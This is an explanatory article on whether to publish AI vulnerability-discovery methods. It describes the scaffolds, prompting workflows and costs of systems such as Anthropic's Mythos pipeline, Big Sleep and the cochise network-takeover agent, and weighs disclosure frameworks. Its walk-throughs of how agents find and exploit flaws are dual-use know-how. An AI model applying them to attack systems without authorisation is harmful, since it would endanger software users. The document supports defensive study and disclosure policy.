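# Information hazards of publishing how AI systems find software vulnerabilities

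## What is published when an AI finds a vulnerability, and why might it be hazardous?

An information hazard is a risk that arises from spreading true information. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and it may apply to the search for security flaws in software. AI developers, security firms and academics now use language models to find these flaws in program code. Many of them then describe their methods in a blog post or paper, and some also publish the instructions they gave the model or the software they built around it. A company's security staff can use this information to find flaws in their own products before anyone else does, but criminals and spies can read it too.

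### Basic terms

Suppose thousands of websites use a small free library to shrink photographs. A picture file records its width, and the library's code uses that number without checking it. If the number is false, the program writes data past the end of the memory it had reserved. This is a vulnerability, a flaw in software that lets someone break its security. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which has coordinated the handling of such flaws since 1988, defines a vulnerability more formally in *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) as a set of conditions or behaviours that "allows the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy".

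A researcher, Ana, notices the missing check. She makes a picture that crashes the library, which shows that the flaw is real and does nothing else. Her picture is a proof of concept. Somebody with more time and worse intentions might make a picture that causes a website's server to hand over its customers' passwords, and that would be an exploit: code or input that uses a vulnerability to achieve an attacker's goal. (CERT/CC uses "exploit" more loosely, for any software that makes use of a vulnerability, even if only to demonstrate it.)

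While the library's maintainers do not know about the flaw, it has no patch and is a zero-day. CERT/CC's *Improving Definitions of Common Terms* lists three meanings of "zero day vulnerability", one of which includes flaws the maintainers know about if they become public before a fix is ready.

In coordinated disclosure, Ana writes to the maintainers privately. They agree on a date, prepare a patch, and release it on that day with an explanation of the problem. CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), guidance that the US cybersecurity agency wrote with four partner organisations, indicates that a good report to the maintainers contains a minimal proof of concept, a written explanation and an assessment of the impact. After the release, the flaw is an N-day, meaning that it is public and patched but still present on every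 website that has not updated. CERT/CC therefore distinguishes the product, which the maintainers repair once, from its instances, the copies that run on each website and that somebody has to update.

An AI system that does Ana's searching has two parts, a model and a scaffold. The model is the trained network that takes in text and produces text; it cannot open a file or start a program on its own. The scaffold, which some writers call a harness, is the software that gives the model tools, runs its actions and organises its attempts. The model reads the library's code and suggests that the width check is missing, then the scaffold runs a test picture and returns the result. This exchange continues until the model reports a flaw or stops without finding one. The transcript is the record of the whole exchange.

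### What a write-up can contain

Ana's employer must now decide what to put in its write-up. The possible contents differ in how much work they leave to the reader.

The least detailed disclosure is a bare claim that a model can find vulnerabilities. Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, had found more than 500 unknown high-severity flaws in open-source libraries with little or no prompting. From such a claim, maintainers learn that an AI search of their own code is probably worth the money and that strangers may soon send them reports, while attackers learn that it is worth paying to search other people's code. Capability scores, such as the share of test flaws that each model finds, also let readers compare models. Defenders can use them to choose a model and to judge how fast they need to patch, and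 attackers can use them to choose among the models they can get. Outsiders cannot tell from a claim or a score how typical the successes are. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, a commentary on a later Anthropic model, argued that nobody outside could judge the showcased examples without knowing how many false alarms the model had also produced.

A prose account of the workflow reveals more, including which code the model looked at first, how many attempts the researchers ran and how they weeded out false reports. A defender can use it to rebuild the procedure and run it on code they know well. An attacker who can program may also rebuild it, though both have to work out the details the account leaves out.

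The finding itself identifies the library, the flaw and the repaired version. Website operators then know to update, and maintainers of similar libraries can check their own code for the same mistake. Attackers learn that they can target anyone who is slow to update, and they can compare the old code with the new to see what the maintainers changed, which gives them a strong hint about where to look.

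A transcript lets defenders check whether the model really worked unaided, where its runs went wrong, and what traces an AI-driven attack leaves behind. It also gives attackers a worked example, which may include the exploit. *MobileCybench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents attack mobile apps, released the scaffold and the test environments but withheld the agents' exploits and run logs, because these would give attackers a working exploit against the tested versions.

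Prompts, the written instructions to the model, are short and easy to copy. A defender can paste them into an existing set-up, and an attacker can do the same after changing the name of the target. Scaffold code saves both of them engineering work. In June 2026, Anthropic released the *Defending Code Reference Harness*, a reference implementation for finding and repairing vulnerabilities. A software team can adapt it to its own code, and an attacker can adapt it to find vulnerabilities without repairing them. Such releases are common in academic work. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) audited 54 papers on offensive AI agents and found that 27 had public source code or prompts.

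A working exploit leaves the reader with the least work to do. Defenders can use it to test whether their systems are exposed and whether a patch or filter stops the attack. An attacker can use it immediately against anyone who has not updated, without understanding how it works. CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* describes "limited disclosure", in which publishers withhold the exploit or other technical details to slow attackers down until a fix is in place.

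Published write-ups combine these kinds of information. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) published scores, a description of the workflow and full walk-throughs of exploits for old, patched flaws, but withheld the details of all flaws that were still unpatched.

### Bostrom's information hazards

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk arising from the spread, or potential spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The paper does not estimate how common or serious such harms are, or how they compare with the benefits of knowledge. Calling a write-up an information hazard therefore identifies a way it could cause harm but does not settle whether to publish it. Four of Bostrom's types fit the publications described above.

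A data hazard is a risk that comes from specific data, such as Bostrom's examples of the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen and the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. The closest equivalent in software is a working exploit for a flaw that many systems still have. Prompts and scaffold code also fall into this category because a reader can run them as they are.

An idea hazard is a general idea that can do harm without the details, because a competent reader can supply them. Bostrom's example is the idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb. He adds that merely showing that something is possible can make others more likely to attempt it and succeed. Even the one-line claim at the bottom of the scale therefore carries information. A criminal group that had dismissed AI bug-hunting as a waste of money has a reason to try again once a credible company reports finding hundreds of bugs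 this way.

An attention hazard can arise from facts that are already public. Someone who wants to do harm must search among many possible methods, and anyone who singles out the most potent ones shortens that search. Public databases list many old vulnerabilities, and a blog post about the two or three that a model used to take complete control of a machine shows readers which ones are worth examining. The fact that a vulnerability was already public therefore doesn't fully justify drawing attention to it. Bostrom saw that this is awkward for defenders in particular, because the better they focus their discussion on their own worst weaknesses, the more useful it becomes to an adversary.

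The template hazard is the most loosely defined of the four. Bostrom meant things that people copy as a whole, such as a firm's processes, its organisational structure or the conduct of a role model. A discovery workflow fits this description well. Each step may be familiar to any security professional, but the workflow is valuable because somebody has already shown that the steps work together.

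Secrecy can also be hazardous, because an adversary who notices an attempt to hide something may conclude that it is valuable. Bostrom gives the example of *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it. An AI developer that announces a powerful method but withholds the details has already released the idea, and has probably drawn attention to it.

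### Findings and methods

Much of the disagreement about publishing depends on the difference between findings and methods, either of which a write-up can reveal. A finding is one particular vulnerability, such as the missing width check. A method is a reusable way of looking for vulnerabilities, consisting of the workflow, the prompts, and the scaffold and its settings.

A finding becomes less dangerous as patches spread, but the danger may rise at first, because a patch is "a roadmap to the bug", as Carlini and colleagues put it, and many systems will not have installed it. The decline can also be slow to begin. On its public disclosure dashboard, Anthropic (2026) counted 5,087 vulnerabilities that it had reported to open-source projects by 2 November 2026, and it knew of patches for 629 of them, about one in eight. The company adds that a released patch may not be widely installed. Some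 flaws are never patched, and CERT/CC uses the term "forever day" when the vendor has gone out of business or stopped supporting the product. Even so, a finding comes with somebody to notify and a date to wait for, both of which coordinated disclosure requires.

A general method for attacking software has no maintainer to notify and no patch to wait for. In *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) compare two researchers. One writes a tool that exploits a single flaw. She can contact the maintainers and withhold the tool until they have patched the flaw or their users have updated. The other builds an agent that attacks whatever its user points it at. Because he has neither option, Happe and colleagues call responsible disclosure "practically infeasible" for such agents. They liken building one to teaching students penetration testing, which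 is breaking into systems with the owner's permission. CERT/CC faced a similar problem when it warned that anyone can fool image classifiers and similar systems trained by gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks. The weakness came from the training procedure, which nobody owned.

Unlike older security tools, these methods can also become more effective after release, because users can often replace the model inside a published scaffold with a newer one without asking its author. Happe and colleagues cite cochise, an open research agent for attacking company networks, whose reported success rate rose by a factor of 16 to 25 with the generation of models that appeared from about November 2025. They observe that researchers in this field have often justified publication by saying that their prototypes worked too badly to be useful to criminals. Even if that was true at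 release, it may not be true of the same code running a newer model two years later.

Findings and methods sometimes overlap. A detailed account of one flaw shows readers a pattern that may recur in other programs, and a transcript contains both the finding and much of the method. A method can also lose some of its value for attacking a given piece of software if the defenders run it first and fix the flaws it finds. But every maintainer has to do this separately, whereas one maintainer's patch fixes a specific flaw for everyone who installs it.

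### Two positions on publishing

Supporters of publication can draw on the older argument for full disclosure. CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* describes this as researchers publishing everything at once, in the belief that customers who know about flaws can press vendors to act and make better buying decisions. Supporters of publishing methods similarly argue that attackers will work out the techniques anyway, while most defenders lack the time and staff to do so and many organisations cannot afford professional testing. They can point to fuzzers, programs that feed software random input until it crashes. When fuzzers first came into large-scale use, people feared that attackers would use them to find more vulnerabilities. Carlini and colleagues recount that attackers did, but fuzzers still became a standard part of defence.

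People who favour withholding methods point out that attackers have less work to do than defenders. An attacker needs only one unpatched flaw, while defenders must sort the reports, write the fixes and get them installed everywhere. Nobody can recall a general-purpose method once it is published, and each new model may make it more dangerous. Happe and colleagues draw on the principle of doing no harm to argue that a tool's maker should withhold it if it would help malicious users significantly more than defenders. For models with offensive capabilities, they recommend structured access, in which the provider keeps the model on its own servers, verifies customers' identities and monitors their use.

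## How do the published discovery systems work, and which part does the work?

A published method can help its readers only as much as it contributed to the result. If nearly all of the result comes from the model, anyone with access to that model already has most of the capability, and withholding the write-up protects very little. Publishing the scaffold could give a weak attacker something they could not have built when most of the result comes from the scaffold. Researchers have described enough systems since 2024 to compare the two contributions, but few ran the experiments needed to separate the model's contribution cleanly from the scaffold's.

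### Anthropic's workflow of April 2026

Carlini and colleagues described a short procedure for finding vulnerabilities with Claude Mythos Preview. They start a container, a sealed-off environment without internet access that holds the target program and its source code. Inside it they run Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose programming agent, with Mythos Preview as the model. They then give the model a one-paragraph prompt that essentially asks it to find a security vulnerability in the program.

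The model then runs the program to test its hypotheses about the code, and it can add debugging code or use a debugger as needed. If it reports a bug, the report includes a proof of concept and steps to reproduce it.

Large projects have thousands of files, and most contain nothing of interest, so the researchers first ask the model to rate every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain interesting bugs. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, while a file that takes in raw data from the internet or checks users' logins gets a 5. In Ana's library, the code that reads the width of a picture would rate near the top. The researchers start with the highest-rated files and give each agent a different one, so they can run many agents in parallel without finding the same bug hundreds of times.

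At the end, they pass the bug reports to one more agent and ask whether each bug is real and interesting. This removes reports that are technically correct but concern situations almost no user will meet. Human contractors then check the most serious reports before anyone writes to the maintainers.

Much of the reliability comes from an older tool, AddressSanitizer, which monitors a running program and reports when it accesses memory it shouldn't. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory errors partly because this tool separates real bugs from imagined ones so well. They sent the makers of the Firefox browser 112 bugs found by an earlier model, and all of them were real. With an automatic check like this, wrong guesses waste only computing time. Other kinds of flaw have no such check. A mistake in the rules about who may read a file doesn't crash anything, so somebody has to decide whether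 the program's behaviour is wrong.

The researchers ran this scaffold about 1,000 times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, at a total cost of under $20,000. The most serious finding was a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash machines remotely, and there were several dozen others. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50. Carlini and colleagues warn that the $50 figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. A budget based on it could be too low by a factor of 400. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a widely used video-processing library, cost roughly $10,000 and found several important vulnerabilities.

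The scaffold took little engineering, since Claude Code and AddressSanitizer already existed. Carlini and colleagues call it simple and say they had used the same one in earlier searches. The post included no code, but a competent programmer could rebuild most of the scaffold from its prose description. The programmer could not rebuild the model, which Anthropic released only to a limited group of partners and open-source developers.

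### Earlier designs

Two years earlier, developers had to supply much more. In June 2024, Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for zero-days, described a research scaffold called Naptime. Language models had done badly on CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests from Meta, and the team suspected that this was partly due to the test conditions. Naptime gave the model tools that a human researcher would use, including a code browser for looking up functions, a Python interpreter for calculations and building test inputs, and a debugger. A fourth tool let the model submit an answer to be checked automatically. The team also let the model reason at length and start afresh several times.

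The best score on the buffer overflow tests, which cover flaws like the one in Ana's library, rose from 0.05 to 1.00. Google described the improvement as up to twentyfold. Part of the gain came from repeated attempts rather than from the tools. The result is still the clearest early evidence that a scaffold can make a model that looks useless at a security task look competent.

Naptime grew into Big Sleep, a joint project with Google DeepMind. In November 2024 the team announced that Big Sleep had found a previously unknown, exploitable memory flaw in SQLite, a small database used in many phones and browsers. The maintainers fixed it before it reached an official release. To find the flaw, the team collected recent changes to SQLite's code, removed the trivial ones, and gave the agent each remaining change with its description, asking it to look for related problems that the change had left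 unfixed. The agent therefore already had guidance from people about roughly where to look and what sort of mistake to expect. Google published the designs of both systems, an account of the SQLite flaw, and extracts from Big Sleep's reasoning, but it did not release the scaffold code.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, were the next step. Red Sky Alliance's *Beyond Vulnerability Discovery* identifies OpenAI's o1-preview, from September 2024, as the first model with the sustained problem-solving that reverse engineering requires. It also notes that within months the security researcher Sean Heelan had used a later model, o3, to find a new vulnerability in the Linux kernel.

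Heelan's experiment is unusually informative because it had almost no scaffold. According to his May 2025 blog post, he sent o3 code and written instructions and read its replies. The model had no tools and could not run anything. As a test, he used a flaw he had already found by hand in ksmbd, the part of the kernel that shares files over a network. He selected about 3,300 lines of relevant code and submitted them 100 times. o3 found the flaw in 8 runs and produced 28 false reports. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 found it in 3 runs out of 100, and the older Sonnet 3.5 never did.

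Heelan then enlarged the selection to about 12,000 lines. o3 found the known flaw only once in 100 runs, but its other reports included a similar flaw that nobody had known about. Heelan published his prompts, so a reader could repeat the experiment for the price of access to the model. The prompts contained little engineering but much expertise. He had chosen the code, explained how that part of the kernel works, and told the model which class of flaw to look for.

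The AI Cyber Challenge produced much larger systems. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran this contest from 2023 to 2025 and asked each team for a system that would find and patch flaws in open-source software without human help. The organisers planted flaws in real programs to score the entries. Team Atlanta won the final in August 2025 with Atlantis, which ran several bug-finding systems in parallel. Atlantis combined language models with fuzzers and with symbolic execution, which works out mathematically which inputs would make a program follow a given path. The security firm Trail of Bits came second with Buttercup, which used models to write better starting inputs for fuzzers and divided patching among several agents. Theori, in third place, relied more on agents that read the code as a human auditor would.

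All seven finalists agreed to release their systems as open-source code, so the contest gives readers far more finished engineering than Google's or Anthropic's descriptions do. Part of that engineering has nothing to do with intelligence. To run unattended on dozens of programs, a system has to compile them, divide up its budget, discard duplicate reports and recover from its own crashes. DARPA put the average cost of a task in the final at about $152.

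In Anthropic's workflow, the model does some of the work that the scaffold did in these earlier projects. According to nebelwelt's *The AIpocalypse or how LLM-based exploitation is the new normal*, people used the systems of 2025 for static analysis (examining code without running it) and essentially told a chatbot to find bugs. The newer agents can run an exploit and, if it fails, improve it by themselves. The Big Sleep team chose the starting points for its agent, and Heelan chose the files. Anthropic's model makes such choices itself, in response to a request that anybody could write.

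### The cochise comparison

The obvious way to measure the model's contribution is to keep the scaffold and change the model. The 16-to-25-fold improvement that Happe and colleagues report for the cochise agent reflects a real trend, but it is weaker evidence of the model's contribution than it may appear.

Cochise starts with control of one Linux machine inside a company's network and tries to take over user accounts, mostly by exploiting weak passwords and careless settings. It does not search source code. A planner keeps a to-do list and chooses the next task. An executor carries out that task by typing commands, reports back, and is then discarded so that its errors do not build up. The test network is the Game of Active Directory, a deliberately insecure practice environment with five Windows servers in three domains, which are groups of accounts and machines managed together.

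Happe and Cito (2025), in *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?*, tested the first version with two OpenAI models, o1 for planning and GPT-4o for the commands. In six two-hour runs, the agent took over one to three accounts per run, 1.8 on average. The average cost was $17.47 per account. Around 36% of the commands failed because the model got the syntax or parameters wrong.

Happe and colleagues cite a second paper, *Cochise* (Happe and Cito, 2026), for the 16-to-25-fold improvement. *Cochise* reports 15.77 accounts per hour with Google's Gemini-3-Flash and 37.75 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, in five runs per model, but does not state a multiplier. The 2025 runs averaged about 0.9 accounts per hour, so the new rates are roughly 17 times higher, which is within the published range, and 41 times higher, which is far above it. Neither paper shows how the range was derived.

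The agent also changed. In the first version, the planner read the complete record of the last task's commands. In the second, it receives a summary and consults a separate store of findings. Both parts of the agent also have a routine for detecting and repairing invalid commands, which may explain some of the gain, since more than a third of the commands in 2025 were invalid. A project blog on the site of netidee, an Austrian funding programme, attributes its 2026 results to "a recent Cochise build".

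Accounts per hour is also an awkward measure of skill. In one run illustrated in the second paper, the agent gained control of a domain controller, the server that stores a domain's accounts, and copied all the credentials on it. An agent that gets slightly further along the same path can collect many accounts at once, so a fortyfold increase in accounts does not mean that the model is forty times as skilled.

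Even so, differences in how results were counted cannot explain a change this large. With either new model, the agent took over at least one domain in every run and all three domains in three runs out of five. The cost per account fell to $0.11 with Gemini-3-Flash and $0.74 with Opus 4.7. The two 2026 results also come from the same scaffold, so comparing them is fairer than comparing results across years. Opus took over accounts 2.4 times as fast as Gemini, but each account cost nearly seven times as much. Results varied widely within both sets of runs, and Happe and Cito think the test network has become too easy to show much further progress.

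In discussing publication, they argue that the offensive capability comes from the models and not from their prototype, because the prototype has only 630 lines of code. They also report that researchers in their field have gradually replaced complicated scaffolds with simpler ones as models improved. *LLMs for Offensive Security* (Happe, 2026) places an early part of this shift in 2024, when built-in support for tools simplified the code and widened the range of attacks.

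The argument holds best for people who can use a frontier model. When Happe and Cito tried mini-SWE-agent, a still simpler programming agent, on the same network, it made the initial break-in but could not go on to a multi-stage compromise. They treat this as an observation about one pairing of scaffold and model. They also cite research in which added structure helped smaller models with attacks across several machines. Small models matter here because people can run them on their own hardware, where no provider can monitor the use or close the account. A good scaffold is more useful to an attacker who chooses a small model for that reason than to a customer of Anthropic or Google.

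### The case for the system

AISLE, which has run its own AI system for finding and patching vulnerabilities since mid-2025, takes the opposite view. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort argues that "the moat in AI cybersecurity is the system, not the model" (a moat is an advantage competitors can't easily copy). He says Anthropic's workflow is very close to what AISLE and others had already built, and that AISLE got its best results with models from other companies.

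Fort divides the work into separate tasks. A system has to scan a large body of code for places worth examining, recognise what is wrong in a given place, sort real flaws from false alarms, and write a correct patch. An attacker, and sometimes a defender, also needs to construct an exploit. These tasks need different amounts of model ability. AISLE's test found that small, cheap models could recognise much of what Mythos had found once somebody had isolated the relevant code. Fort therefore argues that a company can run cheap models over all the code and compensate for their lower intelligence with wider coverage. He says the output depends on speed, price and the expertise built into the scaffold, as well as the model's intelligence.

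The test supports only part of this, because AISLE had isolated the right function before the models started, and that is a large share of the search. Fort acknowledges that the experiments do not show open models discovering and exploiting the flaw from start to finish. They do suggest that much weaker models could do the rest if a scaffold reliably narrowed the search, which makes the narrowing step the sensitive part of any publication. But Anthropic's system narrows the search by briefly asking a model for a ranking from 1 to 5, and the quality of that ranking presumably depends on the model.

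Checking is the other task where the surrounding system seems to matter most. Anthropic's agents check their findings with AddressSanitizer, whose results do not depend on the model's judgement. Cochise has no comparable check and, according to *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (2026), relies entirely on the model's judgement to decide whether an attack has worked. A defender who has to send reports to busy maintainers needs dependable checks more than an attacker does, because an attacker can try the exploit to see whether it works.

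The evidence suggests that success at writing exploits depends more on the model than on the system around it. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 turned Firefox flaws into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the test with Mythos Preview, that model succeeded 181 times. Fort agrees that models of this class outperform weaker models at the most inventive part of building exploits, though he expects the gap to narrow once weaker models have tools.

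Anthropic sells access to models and AISLE has built a system that can use any company's models, so each has a commercial interest in its own answer. The cochise researchers have argued both sides. Another post on the netidee site concluded from earlier prototypes that "architecture matters as much as model capability", which was reasonable when the alternative was GPT-3.5 on its own. To settle the question for current systems, someone would have to run several scaffolds with several models on the same targets and compare every combination. Happe and colleagues recommend a modest version of this, in which authors test every new agent with at least two models.

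### An illustrative calculation

Some arithmetic shows why even a partial contribution from the scaffold can matter. Let *p* be the chance that a single run finds a vulnerability of the kind somebody wants. The chance that one run fails is 1 − *p*, and if the runs are independent, the chance that all *n* of them fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

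A 95% chance of at least one success requires *n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*) runs, rounded up, because the chance that every run fails must drop to 0.05. The values of *p* in the table are illustrative. The price of $20 is close to the upper limit on Anthropic's average cost per run for OpenBSD.

| Chance of success per run | Cost per run | Runs for a 50% chance | Runs for a 95% chance | Cost of a 95% chance |
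|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | $20 | 693 | 2,995 | $59,900 |
| 0.001 | $10 | 693 | 2,995 | $29,950 |
| 0.01 | $20 | 69 | 299 | $5,980 |

If each run has a small probability *p* of finding a vulnerability, a 95% chance of finding at least one takes about 3/*p* runs, and the total cost is that number times the cost of a run. A published method is hazardous to the extent that it raises *p* or lowers the cost of a run. Raising *p* tenfold cuts the total cost tenfold, which could let one person pay for a project that previously required a well-funded group. The same calculation applies to maintainers searching their own code.

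Heelan's experiment provides measured success rates, though from small samples. With the narrow selection of code, o3 succeeded in 8% of runs, so it would need 36 runs for a 95% chance of at least one success. With the wider selection, it succeeded in 1% and would need 299 runs. Sonnet 3.7 succeeded in 3% with the narrow selection and would need 99 runs. In this one case, the choice of code made more difference than the choice between two models of the same period. But the 1% rate comes from a single success in 100 runs, so the real effect of code selection could be much smaller or larger.

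In the OpenBSD runs, the estimated success rate per run, *p*, depends heavily on what counts as success. If only the 27-year-old flaw counts, one run in about 1,000 succeeded, which is compatible with a true *p* anywhere from about 0.00003 to 0.006. If any finding counts, several dozen succeeded, which puts *p* at several per cent. A criminal who needs a way into one particular system faces roughly the lower rate, while a maintainer who wants to remove whatever flaws there are benefits from the higher one.

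The formula also leaves out the work of building the scaffold and checking its reports. Publishing the code of an AI Cyber Challenge system saves a reader a lot of building work, even if *p* stays the same. A description of Anthropic's scaffold saves much less, because there is little to build. False alarms add work for anyone without an automatic check. Heelan had 28 false reports to read for every 8 correct ones.

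Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. Runs of one model on the same code share its blind spots, so repeating the search will not reveal a flaw that the model cannot recognise. Suppose a model can find only half the flaws in a program, each with a 2% chance per run. Its average *p* across all the flaws is 0.01, but no number of runs will find the other half. Giving each agent a different file, as Anthropic does, makes the runs more varied, but *p* then differs from file to file, and a run assigned to the wrong file may have almost no chance of finding the flaw.

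*Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) measured a related effect outside security. It optimised a scaffold for a small open model, GPT-OSS-20B, and compared that system with the larger GPT-OSS-120B on LawBench, a set of legal tasks. When each system had one attempt, the small model led by 16 percentage points. The larger model overtook it at 11 attempts, and after 64 it had solved 60% of the tasks, compared with the small model's 56%. If vulnerability searches behave the same way, a published scaffold will most help people who can afford only a few runs, while those who can pay for hundreds will gain more from a better model.

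## When does publishing a security method help defenders more than attackers?

How much a method contributes to finding vulnerabilities limits how much publishing it can change. Who gains from publication depends on other factors, including whether attackers already know the method and whether defenders can use it sooner or more often. Researchers have studied this balance for more than twenty years, but most considered single flaws or scientific research in general, so their conclusions need adjusting before they apply to a reusable method of finding vulnerabilities.

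### Shevlane and Dafoe's framework

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) ask whether a publication gives more help to people who want to misuse a technology or to people trying to stop them. They set aside the other benefits of open science, so a publication that gives more help to the first group can still be worth having.

In 2019, OpenAI held back the larger versions of its text generator GPT-2 for fear of misuse. It called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Critics used arguments from the same field, saying that attackers would build such models anyway and that defenders needed to study them. Writing afterwards, Shevlane and Dafoe thought the debate had adopted computer security's conclusions as well as its terms.

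Shevlane and Dafoe's framework starts with counterfactual possession, which is whether attackers would get the knowledge without the publication. They might discover it themselves or learn it from other attackers. Another researcher might also publish it soon, but Shevlane and Dafoe tell researchers to ignore this possibility and ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" Otherwise, every group could justify publishing by saying that another group would soon do so.

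To use published knowledge, attackers must also find it, understand it and supply whatever it leaves out, which may be nothing or years of engineering. Publication therefore most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone" of ability, who are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it themselves. The zone shifts with the type of release. A new insight mainly helps capable groups that had narrowly missed it. Code helps weaker groups, because strong ones could write it themselves from the paper, and trained model weights help anyone who cannot afford the training.

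Defenders, too, may already know about a danger or may lack the skill to act on a warning. How much they gain from publication also depends on how many people start working on a fix, whether an effective fix exists, and how much it costs to distribute. In 2003, a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. He knew of no complete remedy except replacing the whole lock system in each building. Publishing a centrifuge design would help defenders even less, because knowing how to enrich uranium does not help anyone build better shelters against a nuclear attack.

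Several features of software vulnerabilities favor publication. Programmers can often write a patch that removes the flaw within weeks, and automatic updates deliver it. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw unaided. Shevlane and Dafoe warn AI researchers against assuming that the same is true of their own work. They give the example of criminals who used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice over the telephone. The criminals exploited people's habit of trusting a familiar voice, a useful habit that nobody can patch. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication harms security on balance in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security.

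### Applying the framework to a discovery method

Work on finding vulnerabilities with AI is both AI research and security research. The flaws it looks for are in software, which maintainers can patch, so the main argument for caution about publishing AI research, that social habits are hard to repair, does not apply. The other factors still give mixed results.

Whether attackers would find a method on their own depends mostly on how simple it is. Anyone with access to a capable model will sooner or later ask it to look for bugs, and telling it to start with the riskiest files is a small further step. The systems from the AI Cyber Challenge took teams of specialists about two years to build, and few criminals would have built one. Among defenders, a large software company would probably also have worked out the simple method itself, but a volunteer who maintains a small library in the evenings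 might never have tried it.

Attackers and defenders can both adopt a method easily if the publication includes prompts or working code. But finding a flaw is only one step in an attack, and whether an attacker can complete the rest depends on the model. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete, working exploit by morning. A short write-up may be enough for a reader with a model like that to develop an attack, though it would have left a reader with a 2024 model far short of one.

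A method can't be patched, so the closest thing to a fix is for maintainers to run it on their own code before attackers do. This works only if maintainers can repair flaws at least as fast as the method finds them, and they often lack the capacity to do so. Protection also spreads slowly, one project at a time.

Given these factors, publishing a very simple method changes little for skilled people on either side and mainly alerts those who had not thought of it. Publishing an elaborate, ready-to-run system helps both sides more. It should favour defenders where active maintainers can run it early, and attackers where the software has no maintainer or its users rarely update.

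### Older disputes about secrecy

*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compares attacks on software flaws under full disclosure and under coordinated disclosure. Full disclosure made attacks start sooner and reach more of the possible targets, but it did not change their total volume. The effect was larger when researchers were reporting many vulnerabilities, perhaps because attackers chose moments when security staff were busy. If so, this bears directly on AI discovery, which produces very large numbers of reports.

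In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), the legal scholar Peter Swire tried to explain why computer scientists distrust secrecy while armies depend on it. He sorted cases by how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders.

| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military | Information sharing |

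Advocates of open source assume that attackers learn little from disclosure, that outside experts will improve the defences, and that the improvements will reach other users. Swire argues that secrecy becomes more useful wherever one of these assumptions fails. An army can tell its own troops about a weakness and order them to fix it, so it gains little from telling the public. Publication helps more when there are many defenders whom nobody can command or reach privately, such as open-source maintainers and their users.

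Swire's other variable is how often attackers can repeat an attack. In an earlier draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, Swire (2001) imagines a pit covered with leaves on the path to a house. It may catch the first trespasser, but later ones will walk around it. Attackers can probe a firewall or a copy of a commercial program thousands of times with little effort and tell each other what they learn, so a defence that relies on a hidden trick soon fails. He contrasts the pit with a hidden camera, which intruders can pass many times without noticing.

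If a company keeps a discovery method to itself, repeated attacks will not expose it, because the company runs the method on its own computers. Outsiders see only the resulting patches, which reveal the flaws but very little about how the company found them. Attackers can still try their own methods on copies of the same software, so secrecy lasts longest for methods that are hard to reinvent. A new method also falls into Swire's information-sharing category, because both attackers and defenders can use it. The obvious policy is then to tell defenders first, if someone can identify them.

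Aitel (2004) objected to Swire's model on the grounds that computer and physical security differ fundamentally. People notice a missing chair but may not know that someone has broken into their computer. Defenders who do not notice attacks cannot learn from them, which weakens the case that exposure improves defences. *Swire on Disclosure*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, praised Swire's paper but pointed out that it ranks variables only as "high" or "low", without numbers. Two people can therefore agree on the model and still put the same publication in different cells.

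A closer precedent for AI scaffolds is the long argument over offensive security tools, the programs that penetration testers use to imitate attackers. According to Litvak (2020), in *VB2020*, opponents of free release object that it arms adversaries and saves them from developing their own tools. Supporters answer that the tools educate defenders, keep testers up to date and bring new people into an understaffed profession. Richard Bejtlich, a critic, asked why anyone would keep improving Empire, a popular attack framework, after predicting that malware authors would go on using it. Miessler, in *comparing offensive security tooling and gun control*, agreed with another researcher, Amit Serper, that testers need such tools to make an organisation's defenders take a threat seriously. Litvak found very little evidence for either position, and set out to map which attackers had adopted which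 tools.

### The 2026 case for publishing proofs of concept

Douglas McKee of the security firm Rapid7 updated the argument in SC Media's *The case for publishing proof-of-concept code in an AI world*. He begins with evidence against his position. In December 2025, attackers used a public proof of concept for React2Shell, a critical flaw in a common website component, against more than 50 organisations within hours.

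McKee still favours publication. He argues that well-funded attackers will write their own exploit for any valuable flaw, and that if researchers do not publish, defenders have to face it without knowing what it looks like. He thinks AI has strengthened this argument because security vendors can now give a published proof of concept to a model and get detection rules within seconds. He concedes that public code lets unskilled attackers run exploits they do not understand, and that reckless disclosure does harm.

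His argument about skilled attackers applies to discovery methods as well as to flaws, but the argument about detection mostly does not. A proof of concept shows what an attack looks like, so a vendor can write a rule to block it. An attacker who uses a published discovery method can search a private copy of the software, where the target's defenders can't detect the search. Defenders gain from such a method only by running it themselves and fixing what it finds.

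### A model of who gets the tool first

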